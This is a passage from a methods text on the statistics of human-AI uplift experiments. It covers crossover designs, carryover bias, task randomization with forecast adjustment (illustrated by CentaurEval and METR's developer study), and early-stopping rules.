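In the example of the report marked out of 100, a parallel design needs 126 people to detect a 10-point gain. If ρ is 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many, or 32. If ρ is 0.2, it needs 40% as many, or 52 after rounding up to equal groups.

Even when ρ is zero, a crossover needs half as many people as a parallel design. In an example from *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, by Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 people in each arm of a parallel design or 32 in each order of a crossover. This part of the saving comes from having everyone do two tasks instead of one, so a fairer comparison is with a parallel design in which everyone also does two tasks.

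| ρ | Parallel, one report each | Parallel, two reports each | Crossover, one report in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 76 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 82 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 96 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 108 | 20 |

When reports from the same person are highly correlated, a second report adds less information in a parallel design but more in a crossover. At the intraclass correlation of 0.30 used earlier, the crossover needs 44 people. It costs $52,800 at the earlier prices for recruitment and reports, compared with $95,200 for the cheapest parallel design.

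A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. Kitchenham and colleagues examined 35 crossover experiments on software engineering methods, most of them their own, and estimated that the correlation is typically between 0.2 and 0.3. They had expected a higher correlation because software managers generally assume that engineers differ widely and consistently in skill. The participants may have been too similar, the tasks too simple or the training too short for those differences to show. At a correlation of 0.25, the report study would need 48 people.

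A small pilot gives a poor estimate of ρ. When Kitchenham and colleagues simulated experiments with a true correlation of 0.25, the estimate was negative in about 24% of samples of ten people and 9% of samples of 30. Researchers can raise the correlation by giving each person several tasks in each condition and averaging the scores, which cancels some of the noise. If single scores correlate at 0.25, averages of five correlate at about 0.63.

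The crossover's advantage shrinks when AI affects people differently, because subtracting a person's two scores does not remove that variation. Suppose AI adds 10 points on average and individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, about the same ratio as for the AI explanations in the toxicity experiment. The crossover then needs 52 people instead of 44, and the parallel design needs 142 instead of 126, so the crossover keeps most of its advantage.

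Variation in how people respond matters more when each person does many tasks. With ten reports in each condition, noise contributes only 56 to the variance of a person's difference, while variation in how people respond contributes 100. More reports per person would reduce only the contribution from noise.

Crossovers may also make recruitment easier, because everyone gets a turn with AI and works without it for only part of the study. But dropout is more damaging, because a person who leaves after the first session has no second score to compare with the first.

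### Practice and carryover

A participant who starts the second session has already done one task, with or without AI. A model of the scores therefore needs two more terms:

score = average + ability + AI effect + practice + carryover + noise

Practice, π, is the change between sessions that everyone shares. Carryover is the additional effect of the first condition on the second session's score: a after working with AI, and u after working unaided. If μ is the average unaided score in the first session and δ is the effect of AI, the expected scores are:

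| Order | First session | Second session | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | μ + δ | μ + π + a | δ − π − a |
| AI second | μ | μ + π + δ + u | δ + π + u |

Averaging the last column gives the crossover's estimate:

estimate = δ + (u − a) / 2

The effect of practice cancels out because it counts against AI in the group that uses AI first and in its favor in the other group. Carryover cancels out only if it is the same after both conditions. Otherwise, the estimate is wrong by half the difference between the two carryovers. *A pattern mixture model for a paired 2×2 crossover design* (2008) concludes that researchers can estimate the true effect only if the carryovers are equal or the gap between sessions is long enough to make both negligible.

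Suppose people average 50 points unaided, AI adds 10, and practice adds 5. Suppose also that people who start with AI learn methods from it that add 6 points to their later unaided work.

| Order | First session | Second session | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| AI second | 50 | 65 | +15 |

The average difference is 7 points, although AI actually adds 10. With 44 people, the study therefore has about 50% power instead of 80%.

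The error can also favor AI. If practice adds 5 points after an unaided session but only 2 after a session with AI, the crossover estimates a benefit of 11.5 points. Some experiments described earlier found that people learned methods from AI, and others found that they did worse without it afterward, so researchers often cannot predict the direction of the bias.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) points out that a two-group crossover also cannot distinguish carryover from a change in the effect of AI, and proposes adding two groups who never switch. The table shows why this helps, using two explanations that predict the same scores for people who switch but different scores for people who don't. In the first, practice adds 5 points and the benefit of AI grows from 10 to 14. In the second, the benefit stays at 10, but practice adds 9 points after unaided work and only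 5 after work with AI.

| Group | First session | Second session if the benefit grows | Second session if AI slows learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| No AI, then AI | 50 | 69 | 69 |
| No AI in either session | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| AI in both sessions | 60 | 69 | 65 |

The groups who switch would have the same scores under both explanations, so only the other two groups can show which is right. The estimate is less precise, because half the participants can no longer be compared with themselves.

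### CentaurEval

CentaurEval, the low-cost coding benchmark mentioned earlier, used a more elaborate crossover. Luo and colleagues wanted tasks that neither people nor AI could easily do alone, so they hid ordinary programming problems behind vague requirements, diagrams and old code. They kept a task template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions and two other models each solved at most one of ten.

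The 45 participants worked in three groups of 15, on software development, machine learning or data science. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4. They did two of the tasks in one session and the other two 24 hours later, to reduce fatigue. A task counted as passed only if the program passed every hidden automated test, including tests of speed and memory use.

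Luo and colleagues randomly selected each person's task order from a balanced set. They also used a Latin square to make each problem appear equally often with and without AI, so that an easy problem could not favor one condition.

Latin squares are also useful for ordering more than two conditions. MacKenzie (2013), in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, warns that an ordinary square can leave one condition following another for most participants. A balanced square avoids this. An evaluator comparing no AI with three models could assign a quarter of the participants to each row:

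| Group | First task | Second task | Third task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | Model 1 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | No AI | Model 3 |
| 3 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 1 | No AI |
| 4 | Model 3 | No AI | Model 2 | Model 1 |

Every condition immediately follows every other condition exactly once. This balances the order of the conditions, but not what people learn from each one.

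In CentaurEval, participants passed more tasks with AI, and the gain was larger on harder tasks.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks passed | 18.89% (17 of 90) | 31.11% (28 of 90) |
| Easy tasks passed | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium tasks passed | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Hard tasks passed | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| Average share of tests passed | 33.5% | 50.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 alone passed 0.67% of tasks, or 2.89% when a researcher fixed procedural problems such as missing software. These rates are low partly because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well the model handles ordinary programming.

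People's results with and without AI differed significantly (P = 0.007) in a sign test, which counts how many comparisons favor each condition and ignores ties. If the test compared each person's two totals, that P value is consistent with 13 people doing better with AI, two doing worse and 30 doing equally well. Treating the 180 attempts as independent would have given a P value of about 0.06, so comparing people with themselves made the evidence considerably stronger.

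### Does order matter less for experts?

Luo and colleagues argue that order effects were a minor concern because their participants were expert users, and cite a textbook by MacKenzie for the claim that order has minimal influence on experts. This is plausible for order effects that come from learning the tools. Participants had to be proficient in the code editor and to have used AI coding assistants at least three times a week in the past month, so few would have spent the first session learning how Copilot worked.

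But someone who knows how to use Copilot can still learn a new way to solve a problem from it. The participants were students and recent graduates with an average age of 21, and 23 of the 45 said the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach. Some may have reused such an approach in a later unaided task, which would make the measured benefit of AI too small.

The evidence on order effects comes from a questionnaire in which participants reported, on average, that earlier tasks had little influence on later ones. Such ratings are weak evidence because people can badly misjudge their own performance, as the developers in METR's first study did. Separate pass rates for people who started with AI and people who started without it would have been more informative, though imprecise with about 22 people in each group.

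MacKenzie is more cautious in the 2013 note. It recommends separate groups if there is any sign that skill might transfer asymmetrically, meaning that people carry over more from one condition to the other than they do in the reverse order. Counterbalancing the order already cancels ordinary practice effects, for experts and beginners alike. The claim about experts therefore depends on whether they carry over equal amounts from both conditions, and a general insensitivity to task order is only indirect evidence of that.

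Carryover is still unlikely to explain the whole result. In a simple two-session version of the study, if AI had no effect, carryover would have to be 24 points larger for people who started unaided to produce a 12-point gain, and 24 points is more than the unaided pass rate of 19%. CentaurEval is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helped these participants on these tasks, but less reliable evidence about how much.

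### A crossover with a one-week washout

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 34 computer engineering undergraduates in Florence, with a one-week washout between its two sessions (*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*). The students inspected software requirements (statements of what a program should do) for problems such as vague pronouns and contradictions, and judged whether each problem was harmful.

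Before the experiment, the students attended a lesson on inspecting requirements and writing prompts. The researchers then divided them into two groups of 17, matched on self-rated skill at inspection and at using language models. One group worked unaided in the first session and with ChatGPT in the second, and the other did the reverse. Everyone inspected requirements for the video game Arkanoid in the first session and for Snake in the second. The two documents were similar in length and had 21 and 19 problems.

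Students were less accurate at finding problems when they used ChatGPT. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, was about 8 percentage points lower, although the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped. ChatGPT made no clear difference to how long the students took or how well they judged whether a problem was harmful.

The washout did not return the students to their starting level. After statistical adjustment, students who began unaided improved by about 12 points in the second session, and those who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7. Some of this improvement may be due to the change of document, because nobody inspected the Snake document first. A difference in difficulty between the documents would cancel out in the comparison of ChatGPT with unaided work, but it would distort an estimate of how much the students learned.

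Broccia and colleagues interpret the gap between 12 and 7 as evidence that starting with ChatGPT slows learning. It may, but their design is poorly suited to showing this. One group gained access to ChatGPT between sessions and the other lost it, and a crossover uses this same difference between the groups' improvements to measure the effect of ChatGPT. In the notation above, the unadjusted difference is 2δ + u − a. Separating the effect of ChatGPT from unequal carryover requires either strong assumptions or a comparison between different people, and each group had only 17.

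If the 5-point gap in learning is real, a simple crossover estimate would make ChatGPT look 2.5 points better than it was. ChatGPT would then have reduced these novices' accuracy by more than reported.

### What washout can remove

A break gives people time to rest and forget details, but it cannot reliably remove a skill they have learned. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) notes that washout removes only biological carryover, such as a drug still in the body. In an AI study, the most worrying carryover is a better way to structure a report or find a bug, which people might remember for years.

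Even when an effect does fade, researchers usually don't know before a study how long the washout must be, according to *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018), which used a crossover to compare work in noisy and normal conditions. Noise suits a crossover much better than AI does, because its effects probably fade soon after it stops. A longer break also gives participants more time to practice with AI on their own, which can add new differences while old ones fade.

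Researchers can also let people settle into the new condition before measuring them. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) calls this an active washout, in which patients start the next treatment but researchers delay measurement until its effect is steady. In an AI evaluation, researchers could leave the first task or two after a switch unscored. This would give participants time to get used to working without suggestions again, but they would still know any methods they had learned.

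Using a different kind of task in each session may reduce carryover more than a longer break, because a method learned on one task is then less useful on the next. However, a person's scores on very different tasks are usually less correlated, so the study needs more people.

### Why researchers cannot simply test for carryover

Most published crossover experiments in software engineering do little to address carryover. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments from 48 papers published since 2015.

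| How the researchers dealt with carryover | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Included it in the main statistical model | 2 (3%) |
| Tested it separately | 6 (9%) |
| Only acknowledged it as a limitation | 17 (25%) |
| Ignored it or claimed that the design made it negligible | 42 (63%) |

Only three of the experiments had a washout period. One lasted 30 minutes, another a day, and the length of the third was not reported. Practice across the field is probably worse, because the review covered only papers that cited a set of guidelines on analyzing crossovers.

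The 3% figure makes the analyses look worse than they were, because the guidelines accept an acknowledgment of carryover when the design cannot separate it from other effects. Designs with two groups and two sessions usually cannot, even if the model includes a carryover term.

The obvious test for carryover adds up each person's two scores and compares the average totals of the two groups. Practice and the effect of AI are the same in both totals, so any difference beyond chance is due to carryover or to a change in the effect of AI. MacKenzie recommends a similar check for a difference between groups. But adding scores does not remove ability in the way that subtracting them does. The variance of a person's total is:

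2σ²(1 + ρ)

In the report example, the variance of a person's summed scores is 1,040, compared with 560 for the difference between their scores. The carryover test also compares groups of different people, so it has the same weakness as a parallel design. With 44 people, it has less than a 10% chance of detecting the 6-point carryover that reduced the estimate from 10 points to 7. Detecting that carryover with 80% power takes about 910 people.

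The experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had a median of 21 participants. If the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.25, a crossover of that size can detect an effect of about 0.75 standard deviations. Its test for carryover can detect only a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence that carryover is absent.

Some researchers test for carryover first and use only the first session's scores if the test is significant. The same scores then affect both the choice of analysis and its result. If the people who start with AI happen to be unusually able, their high totals can look like carryover, and the first-session comparison will then look like a benefit from AI. In the report example, testing for carryover at the 10% level and for the effect of AI at the 5% level raises the risk of a false positive to nearly 8%.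 Researchers can avoid this by naming the main analysis in advance.

Using only the first session also gives up the extra precision of comparing each person with themselves. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* reports the criticism that this defeats the purpose of running a two-period crossover.

Longer crossovers, in which people switch several times, provide more information about carryover but usually rely on assumptions about how it works. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) describes two common assumptions: carryover lasts for only one period, and it does not depend on the next treatment. Both are doubtful for AI, because a method learned from the AI in one session can help in every later session and may help most in sessions without the AI.

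### When a parallel design is safer

Researchers have to weigh a crossover's smaller standard error against its possible bias. The first session of a crossover is a parallel experiment with one task per person, so the two designs are easy to compare. For the report example, the table gives the difference in carryover at which both designs have the same typical total error from chance and bias.

| People in the study | Standard error, crossover | Standard error, first session only | Difference in carryover that makes them equal |
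|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 3.6 points | 6.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |

With the 6-point carryover in the earlier example, the crossover is more accurate than the parallel design with 44 people but less accurate with 400. An evaluator who can recruit only a few experts therefore has good reason to accept some carryover, while one with hundreds of crowd workers has much less reason to.

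Crossovers suit short tasks that practiced users do often, such as reading medical scans, where help with one case reveals little about the next. They are a poor choice when a task teaches people a procedure or when the AI explains its methods at length. In the Active Site trial, for example, novices who had spent eight weeks learning laboratory techniques with AI would no longer have been novices at the start of a second eight weeks without it.

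Crossover designs require particular caution in misuse studies if the AI might teach people methods that they can later use without it. Participants who used the AI first would then do better in the control condition, making the measured uplift too small, and false reassurance about misuse could lead to harm. A parallel design would need more people, but it avoids this problem because its control group doesn't use the AI during the study.

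## Randomizing tasks and adjusting for their expected difficulty

A crossover gives each participant one period of work with AI and one without. If participants have many separate tasks to do, researchers can instead randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI. Differences in ability between participants still mostly cancel out, and neither condition always comes second.

When researchers randomize tasks, differences in task length become a large source of noise. One bug may take ten minutes to fix and another four hours, and more of the long ones may end up in one arm by chance. Researchers can remove some of this noise by asking participants, before each task is assigned to an arm, how long they expect it to take, and then adjusting for those estimates in the analysis.

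### METR's early-2025 study

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the developer study discussed earlier, used this design. Each of its 16 developers listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split it where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

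METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers worked in any order they liked, submitted their code for review, and reported how long they had actively worked on each task before and after the review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

Developers listed their tasks before randomization, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or pull requests lack this protection, because an assistant that writes longer code or leads people to split their work into smaller pieces raises those counts even if no more work gets done.

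METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The result applies to AI tools used from February to June 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and is weak evidence about current tools. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably doing more to speed developers up than it had a year earlier.

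Misreported times do not seem to explain the slowdown. On tasks with usable screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found a 25% slowdown using the recordings' length and 24% using the developers' own reports. They also had to fill in the time spent after review for 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. When they assumed an hour for the unreviewed tasks in one condition and nothing for those in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

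The study measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs from the effect of using it. In the labeled recordings, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used some on three of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. By the earlier formula for contamination, the measured effect is about 78% of the effect of using AI, so using AI would slow developers by about 25%. This estimate is rough because METR labeled the shorter recordings first.

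### The regression

Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown with this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + γ × log(forecast) + ε

Time is how long the task took, and AI equals 1 if the coin toss allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The forecast is the developer's estimate of the time without AI, which the equation uses for every task, whichever condition it ended up in. The other terms are:

- α sets the general level of the times. It is the same in both conditions, so it drops out of the comparison.
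- β is the effect of allowing AI. It was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer.
- γ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts. At 1, a task with double the forecast takes twice as long, and at 0 the forecast is useless. The published figures imply a value somewhere around 0.8, at which doubling the forecast multiplies the time by about 1.7.
- ε is everything else, such as an unexpected complication or a distracted afternoon.

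Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which suits task times because a tool is more likely to change them by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. Taking logarithms also stops a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that this model assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same percentage. The assumption is surely false, but the error it causes is limited. METR assigned AI at random, so β still estimates an average effect when individual effects differ. Recht would have preferred that METR simply report the mean and standard deviation in each condition. Those means give a larger slowdown, 34%, partly because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be harder.

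### How adjustment saves participants

Using information like the forecasts in this way is called covariate adjustment. It works because some of the variation in the outcome is predictable before the experiment starts. The regression subtracts the predictable part, and only the remainder contributes to the standard error:

variance with adjustment = variance without adjustment × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the outcome's variance within each arm that the earlier information predicts. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation between predictor and outcome. The required sample size shrinks by the same factor as the variance.

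The method works equally well when researchers randomize people. In the example of the report marked out of 100, a parallel design needs 63 people per arm. Researchers could first have everyone write a short unaided report and use its mark as the predictor.

| Correlation with the earlier mark | R² | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 58 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 48 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 41 |
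| 0.7 | 49% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 12 |

A predictor with a correlation of only 0.3 reduces the required sample by just five people per arm. Strong predictors are uncommon in medicine. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) reanalyzed 50 trials and found that adjustment cut the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. AI evaluators may do better, because they can ask for a forecast of how long each task will take before timing it, or test people on the same kind of work.

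A simpler method subtracts the earlier score from the later one, which fixes γ at 1 instead of estimating it. If both scores vary equally, subtraction reduces the variance only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, subtraction increases the variance by 20%, whereas regression reduces it by 16%.

Regression has smaller risks of its own. According to *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024), an ordinary regression does not lose precision in large samples if the arms are equal in size or the treatment affects everyone equally. Otherwise it can be less precise than no adjustment, which can be fixed by fitting the relationship between predictor and outcome separately in each arm. But in the reanalysis of 50 trials, fitting the arms separately sometimes lost precision in the smaller trials. METR's split of 55% to 45% was close enough to equal for the ordinary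 regression to be a reasonable choice.

### How much METR's forecasts helped

The developers misjudged the effect of AI but were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Squaring these correlations suggests that adjusting for the forecasts could remove 35% to 41% of the variance in actual times.

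Lijo analyzed METR's public data in two ways, each with and without the forecasts. The first compares times on a typical task (the geometric mean), as METR's regression does. The second compares the average number of hours, which gives long tasks more weight.

| Comparison | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | +23% (+0.8% to +50.0%) | +19% (−0.2% to +41.6%) |
| Average hours | +34% (+8.7% to +64.4%) | +24% (+0.4% to +53.2%) |

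Adjusting for the forecasts changed the estimates because the two groups of tasks differed slightly in expected difficulty. Developers had expected the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI to take 116 minutes on average without it, compared with 106 for the others. A gap of this size arises easily by chance (P = 0.28), but an unadjusted comparison counts it as an effect of AI.

The forecasts also narrowed the interval for the typical task. On the log scale, the narrowing corresponds to a 23% cut in variance, which is less than the correlations implied. The correlations are for minutes rather than logarithms, and with only 16 developers, both figures are rough estimates. The forecasts therefore improved precision by about as much as 70 to 170 extra tasks would have. Developers were paid about $300 per task, so even 70 more would have cost about $21,000, while a forecast takes a developer a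 minute or two.

Adjusting for the forecasts did not narrow the interval for average hours, relative to the size of the estimate. A few tasks that ran far over their forecasts probably dominate those averages.

The two rows also measure different things. A manager who wants to know how many hours a team will need should look at average hours, where the slowdown was 24%. One measure can even show a slowdown while the other shows a saving. Lijo gives an example in which a tool makes the typical task 10.5% slower but reduces total hours by 10.4%, because it saves time on the longest tasks. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

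Researchers should also choose the adjustment in advance. In this study the unadjusted estimates were further from zero, so an analyst who wanted to report a large slowdown would have been tempted to leave the forecasts out of the analysis.

### Why only earlier information is safe

The developers' forecasts in METR's study are safe to adjust for because they were made before the tasks were randomized, so AI could not have influenced them. Adjusting for something that AI can change may remove part of the estimated effect or even reverse it.

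Adjusting for the length of the finished code, for example, can make AI appear to save time when it adds time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes and 100 lines of code without AI, and 120 minutes and 150 lines with it, so AI makes the task 20% slower. An analyst who adjusts for length would compare the AI version with an unaided task of 150 lines, which might take 150 minutes, and conclude that AI saves 20% of the time. This risk is realistic, because METR's developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.16).

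METR also asked developers to rate the effort each task required, but only after they finished it. If AI makes work feel easier, adjusting for these ratings would compare AI-assisted tasks with unaided tasks that were easier to begin with.

Forecasts made in advance can still mislead unless researchers use the same kind for every task. If METR had used the forecast with AI for tasks that allowed it and the forecast without AI for the rest, the regression would have compared the task times in each condition with what the developers expected for that condition. Since they expected AI to save time, the slowdown would have looked much larger.

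Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, notes that the public dataset lacks some variables for the earlier tasks. METR began asking how familiar each task was only halfway through the study. Familiarity might have been a useful second predictor, but researchers can make full use of a predictor only if they collect it from the start.

### Blocking

Blocking, which is stratification applied to tasks rather than people, uses the same information before the coin toss instead of afterward. Suppose a developer has four tasks with forecasts of 20, 30, 110 and 120 minutes. If researchers toss a coin for each task, there is a one-in-eight chance that both long tasks land in one condition and both short ones in the other. If they pair the two short tasks and the two long ones, and toss one coin per pair, each condition always gets one short task and one long one.

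*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends stratifying in advance when researchers already have the information to do so, partly because adjusting afterward loses a little precision if the predictor turns out to be useless. METR tried a form of blocking on 25 early tasks but gave it up because blocking needs several similar tasks at the same time, and developers often submitted only a few. Without those 25 tasks, the estimated slowdown is 20%.

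METR probably lost little precision by not blocking. The uneven split between 136 and 110 tasks raised the variance by only about 1% over an equal split, and the regression corrected for the difference in forecasts. Blocking is more valuable in a study of 20 or 30 tasks, where chance can leave the conditions badly unbalanced.

### What the study could detect

A published confidence interval contains enough information to work out a study's power. On the log scale, the interval from +2% to +39% extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so:

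standard error = [log(1.39) − log(1.02)] / (2 × 1.96) = 0.079

Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.221. Since e^0.221 is 1.25 and e^−0.221 is 0.80, the study had 80% power to detect a 25% increase or a 20% decrease in task time.

A 10% cut is a change of 0.105 on the log scale, so detecting it takes 246 × (0.221 / 0.105)², or about 1,100 tasks. The last column of the table assumes that the forecasts removed 23% of the variance, as in Lijo's analysis.

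| Cut in task time | Tasks needed with forecasts | Tasks needed without forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46 | 60 |
| 30% | 95 | 120 |
| 20% | 240 | 310 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 4,600 | 5,900 |

These figures assume that the number of developers grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so a 10% cut requires about 70 developers. The earlier figure of 1,350 tasks was for a 10% slowdown, which is a slightly smaller change on the log scale.

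The study measured a 19% slowdown but could reliably detect only slowdowns of 25% or more, so the exact size of its estimate deserves little confidence. An estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be statistically significant. If the true slowdown was 10%, the study had less than a one-in-four chance of a significant result, and any such result would have overstated the slowdown.

The study is much stronger evidence against the forecasts than for a slowdown. If AI had cut task time by the 24% that developers expected, the study would have had about a 93% chance of finding a significant speedup. Instead, its interval excludes any speedup, and even Lijo's wider interval excludes a saving of more than 0.2%. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) also described the finding that people misjudge their own speedup as more robust than the slowdown.

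### Sixteen developers

Sixteen developers are a small sample to generalize from, and the effective sample is slightly smaller because they contributed very unequally. The most active developer completed 28 tasks and the least active completed two, while the five most active completed 46% of the total. The average effect therefore depends heavily on a few people and their projects.

Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI, according to the individual estimates. If AI had no effect and each developer was equally likely to be faster or slower, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The split is weak evidence of a general slowdown, but it shows that one or two extreme cases did not produce the whole result.

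Most of the extra width in Lijo's interval comes from having so few developers. With only 16, the analysis multiplies the standard error by 2.13 instead of 1.96, because a small group gives a less reliable estimate of how much developers vary. Recruiting 60 developers with four tasks each would lower the multiplier to 2.00 and cover a wider range of projects, but recruitment and training would cost more.

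### Tasks that affect one another

Recht's more serious objection is that the tasks are not independent. A developer may learn something from one task that speeds up the next, and a long task may tire the developer. The standard analysis assumes that the time a task takes depends only on that task's own condition.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. If developers do their tasks in an order fixed before the tasks are randomly assigned, tasks with AI and tasks without it are equally likely to follow a task done with AI. Ordinary practice and tiredness then add noise but don't favor either condition.

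However, the study can miss some effects entirely. Suppose every task done with AI leaves behind code that the developer understands poorly, and this adds ten minutes to the next task. If half the tasks are done with AI, tasks in both conditions take five minutes longer on average, so the difference between them does not change. A team that used AI for everything would lose ten minutes on every task, but the experiment would not detect this delay.

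The balance is also lost when developers choose the order after seeing the assignments, as METR allowed. If a developer in the same example does all the unaided tasks before the AI tasks, nearly the whole ten-minute delay falls on the AI tasks. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the order in advance and revealing each task's condition just before the developer starts it. This would be less realistic, because developers normally choose their next task.

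### Dropped tasks and parallel agents

Developers can also undo the randomization by finishing only the tasks they like. The developers in METR's study had promised to complete every task, but three of them left seven no-AI tasks undone and four left six AI tasks undone. They deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that proved too hard. If developers drop hard tasks mainly when they cannot use AI, AI looks slower than it is.

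Becker and colleagues found little sign of this. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished every task they had promised, and developers said the AI rule had not led them to drop tasks. The two conditions also had similar numbers of unfinished tasks. In METR's late-2025 experiment, by contrast, developers withheld or abandoned tasks because of the rule often enough to make the results unreliable.

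AI agents that work unattended create a different problem by making time per task ambiguous. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes unaided. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, does something else for 30 minutes while the agent works, and then checks the result for ten minutes. AI saves 67% of the time if only the developer's active minutes count, but 17% if the task is timed from start to finish. If the developer spends the 30 minutes on a no-AI task and the agent keeps interrupting, that task takes longer, which makes AI look even better by comparison.

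In early 2025 most developers worked with AI on one thing at a time, so active time was a reasonable measure. For people who run several agents at once, researchers could randomize whole days and count how much work gets finished. But they would then need a measure of output that AI cannot inflate, a problem that METR's fixed list of tasks avoided.

### Randomizing people instead

Randomizing people rather than tasks avoids most of these problems. Each person works in one condition throughout, so tasks with and without AI cannot affect one another unless participants share their work. People can also run as many agents as they like if researchers measure total output. But METR notes that this design has lower statistical power.

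*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) randomly assigned 45 developers to use GitHub Copilot and 50 to work without it. All of them had the same task, writing a simple web server. Thirty-five in each group finished both the task and a survey. Those with Copilot took 56% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

That interval is 68 percentage points wide, compared with 37 in METR's study, although the Copilot trial had more than four times as many developers. METR's estimate is more precise mostly because the study collected 3.5 times as many tasks, and its variance was roughly 3.4 times smaller. Randomizing tasks rather than people allowed METR to use 15 tasks from each developer without differences in ability adding much noise to the comparison.

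If METR had randomized developers instead of tasks, the loss of power would have depended on how much the developers differed after the regression adjusted for the forecasts. Becker and colleagues report that differences between developers explained very little of the variation that remained after this adjustment. If they explained 5% of it, METR would have needed about 1.7 times as many developers to reach the same power.

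Good forecasts therefore help a study that randomizes people, because they predict which tasks are long and account for some of the differences between people. But the forecasts may get worse as developers lose the habit of working without AI and find it harder to guess how long unaided work would take.

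## Sequential testing and stopping early

Randomizing tasks and adjusting for forecasts reduce the number of participants an evaluation needs. Researchers can sometimes reduce this number further during the study by testing the results at intervals and stopping once they are clear. This takes planning, because an ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false-positive rate only if researchers run it once.

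### Why repeated looks mislead

Even if an assistant has no effect on people's work, the difference between the arms drifts up and down by chance as scores come in. A researcher who tests the difference once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing five times and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance, because any of the five tests could happen when the difference is unusually large.

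*Improving Your Statistical Inferences* (Lakens) and *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* (Zhang) give the resulting error rates for equally spaced looks (analyses of all the data so far).

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five separate studies would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at the same study do so less often because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. But the rate rises with each additional look, and a researcher who could keep collecting data and testing forever would be certain to get a false positive eventually.

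Researchers can make this mistake unintentionally. A team that gets P = 0.08 from 126 people, recruits 30 more and tests again has tested the data twice, even if it planned to test only once.

### Planned looks and stopping boundaries

In a group sequential design, researchers decide in advance how many times to analyze the data and how large a difference at each analysis would stop the study. These limits, called stopping boundaries, are stricter than the usual 1.96 standard errors, so that the chance of a false positive across all the analyses stays at 5%.

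Pocock's boundary is the same number of standard errors at every look. With four looks, it is 2.36. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls as data accumulate:

boundary = 2.02 / √(share of the planned data collected)

With four looks, the thresholds are 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02 standard errors, so the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one.

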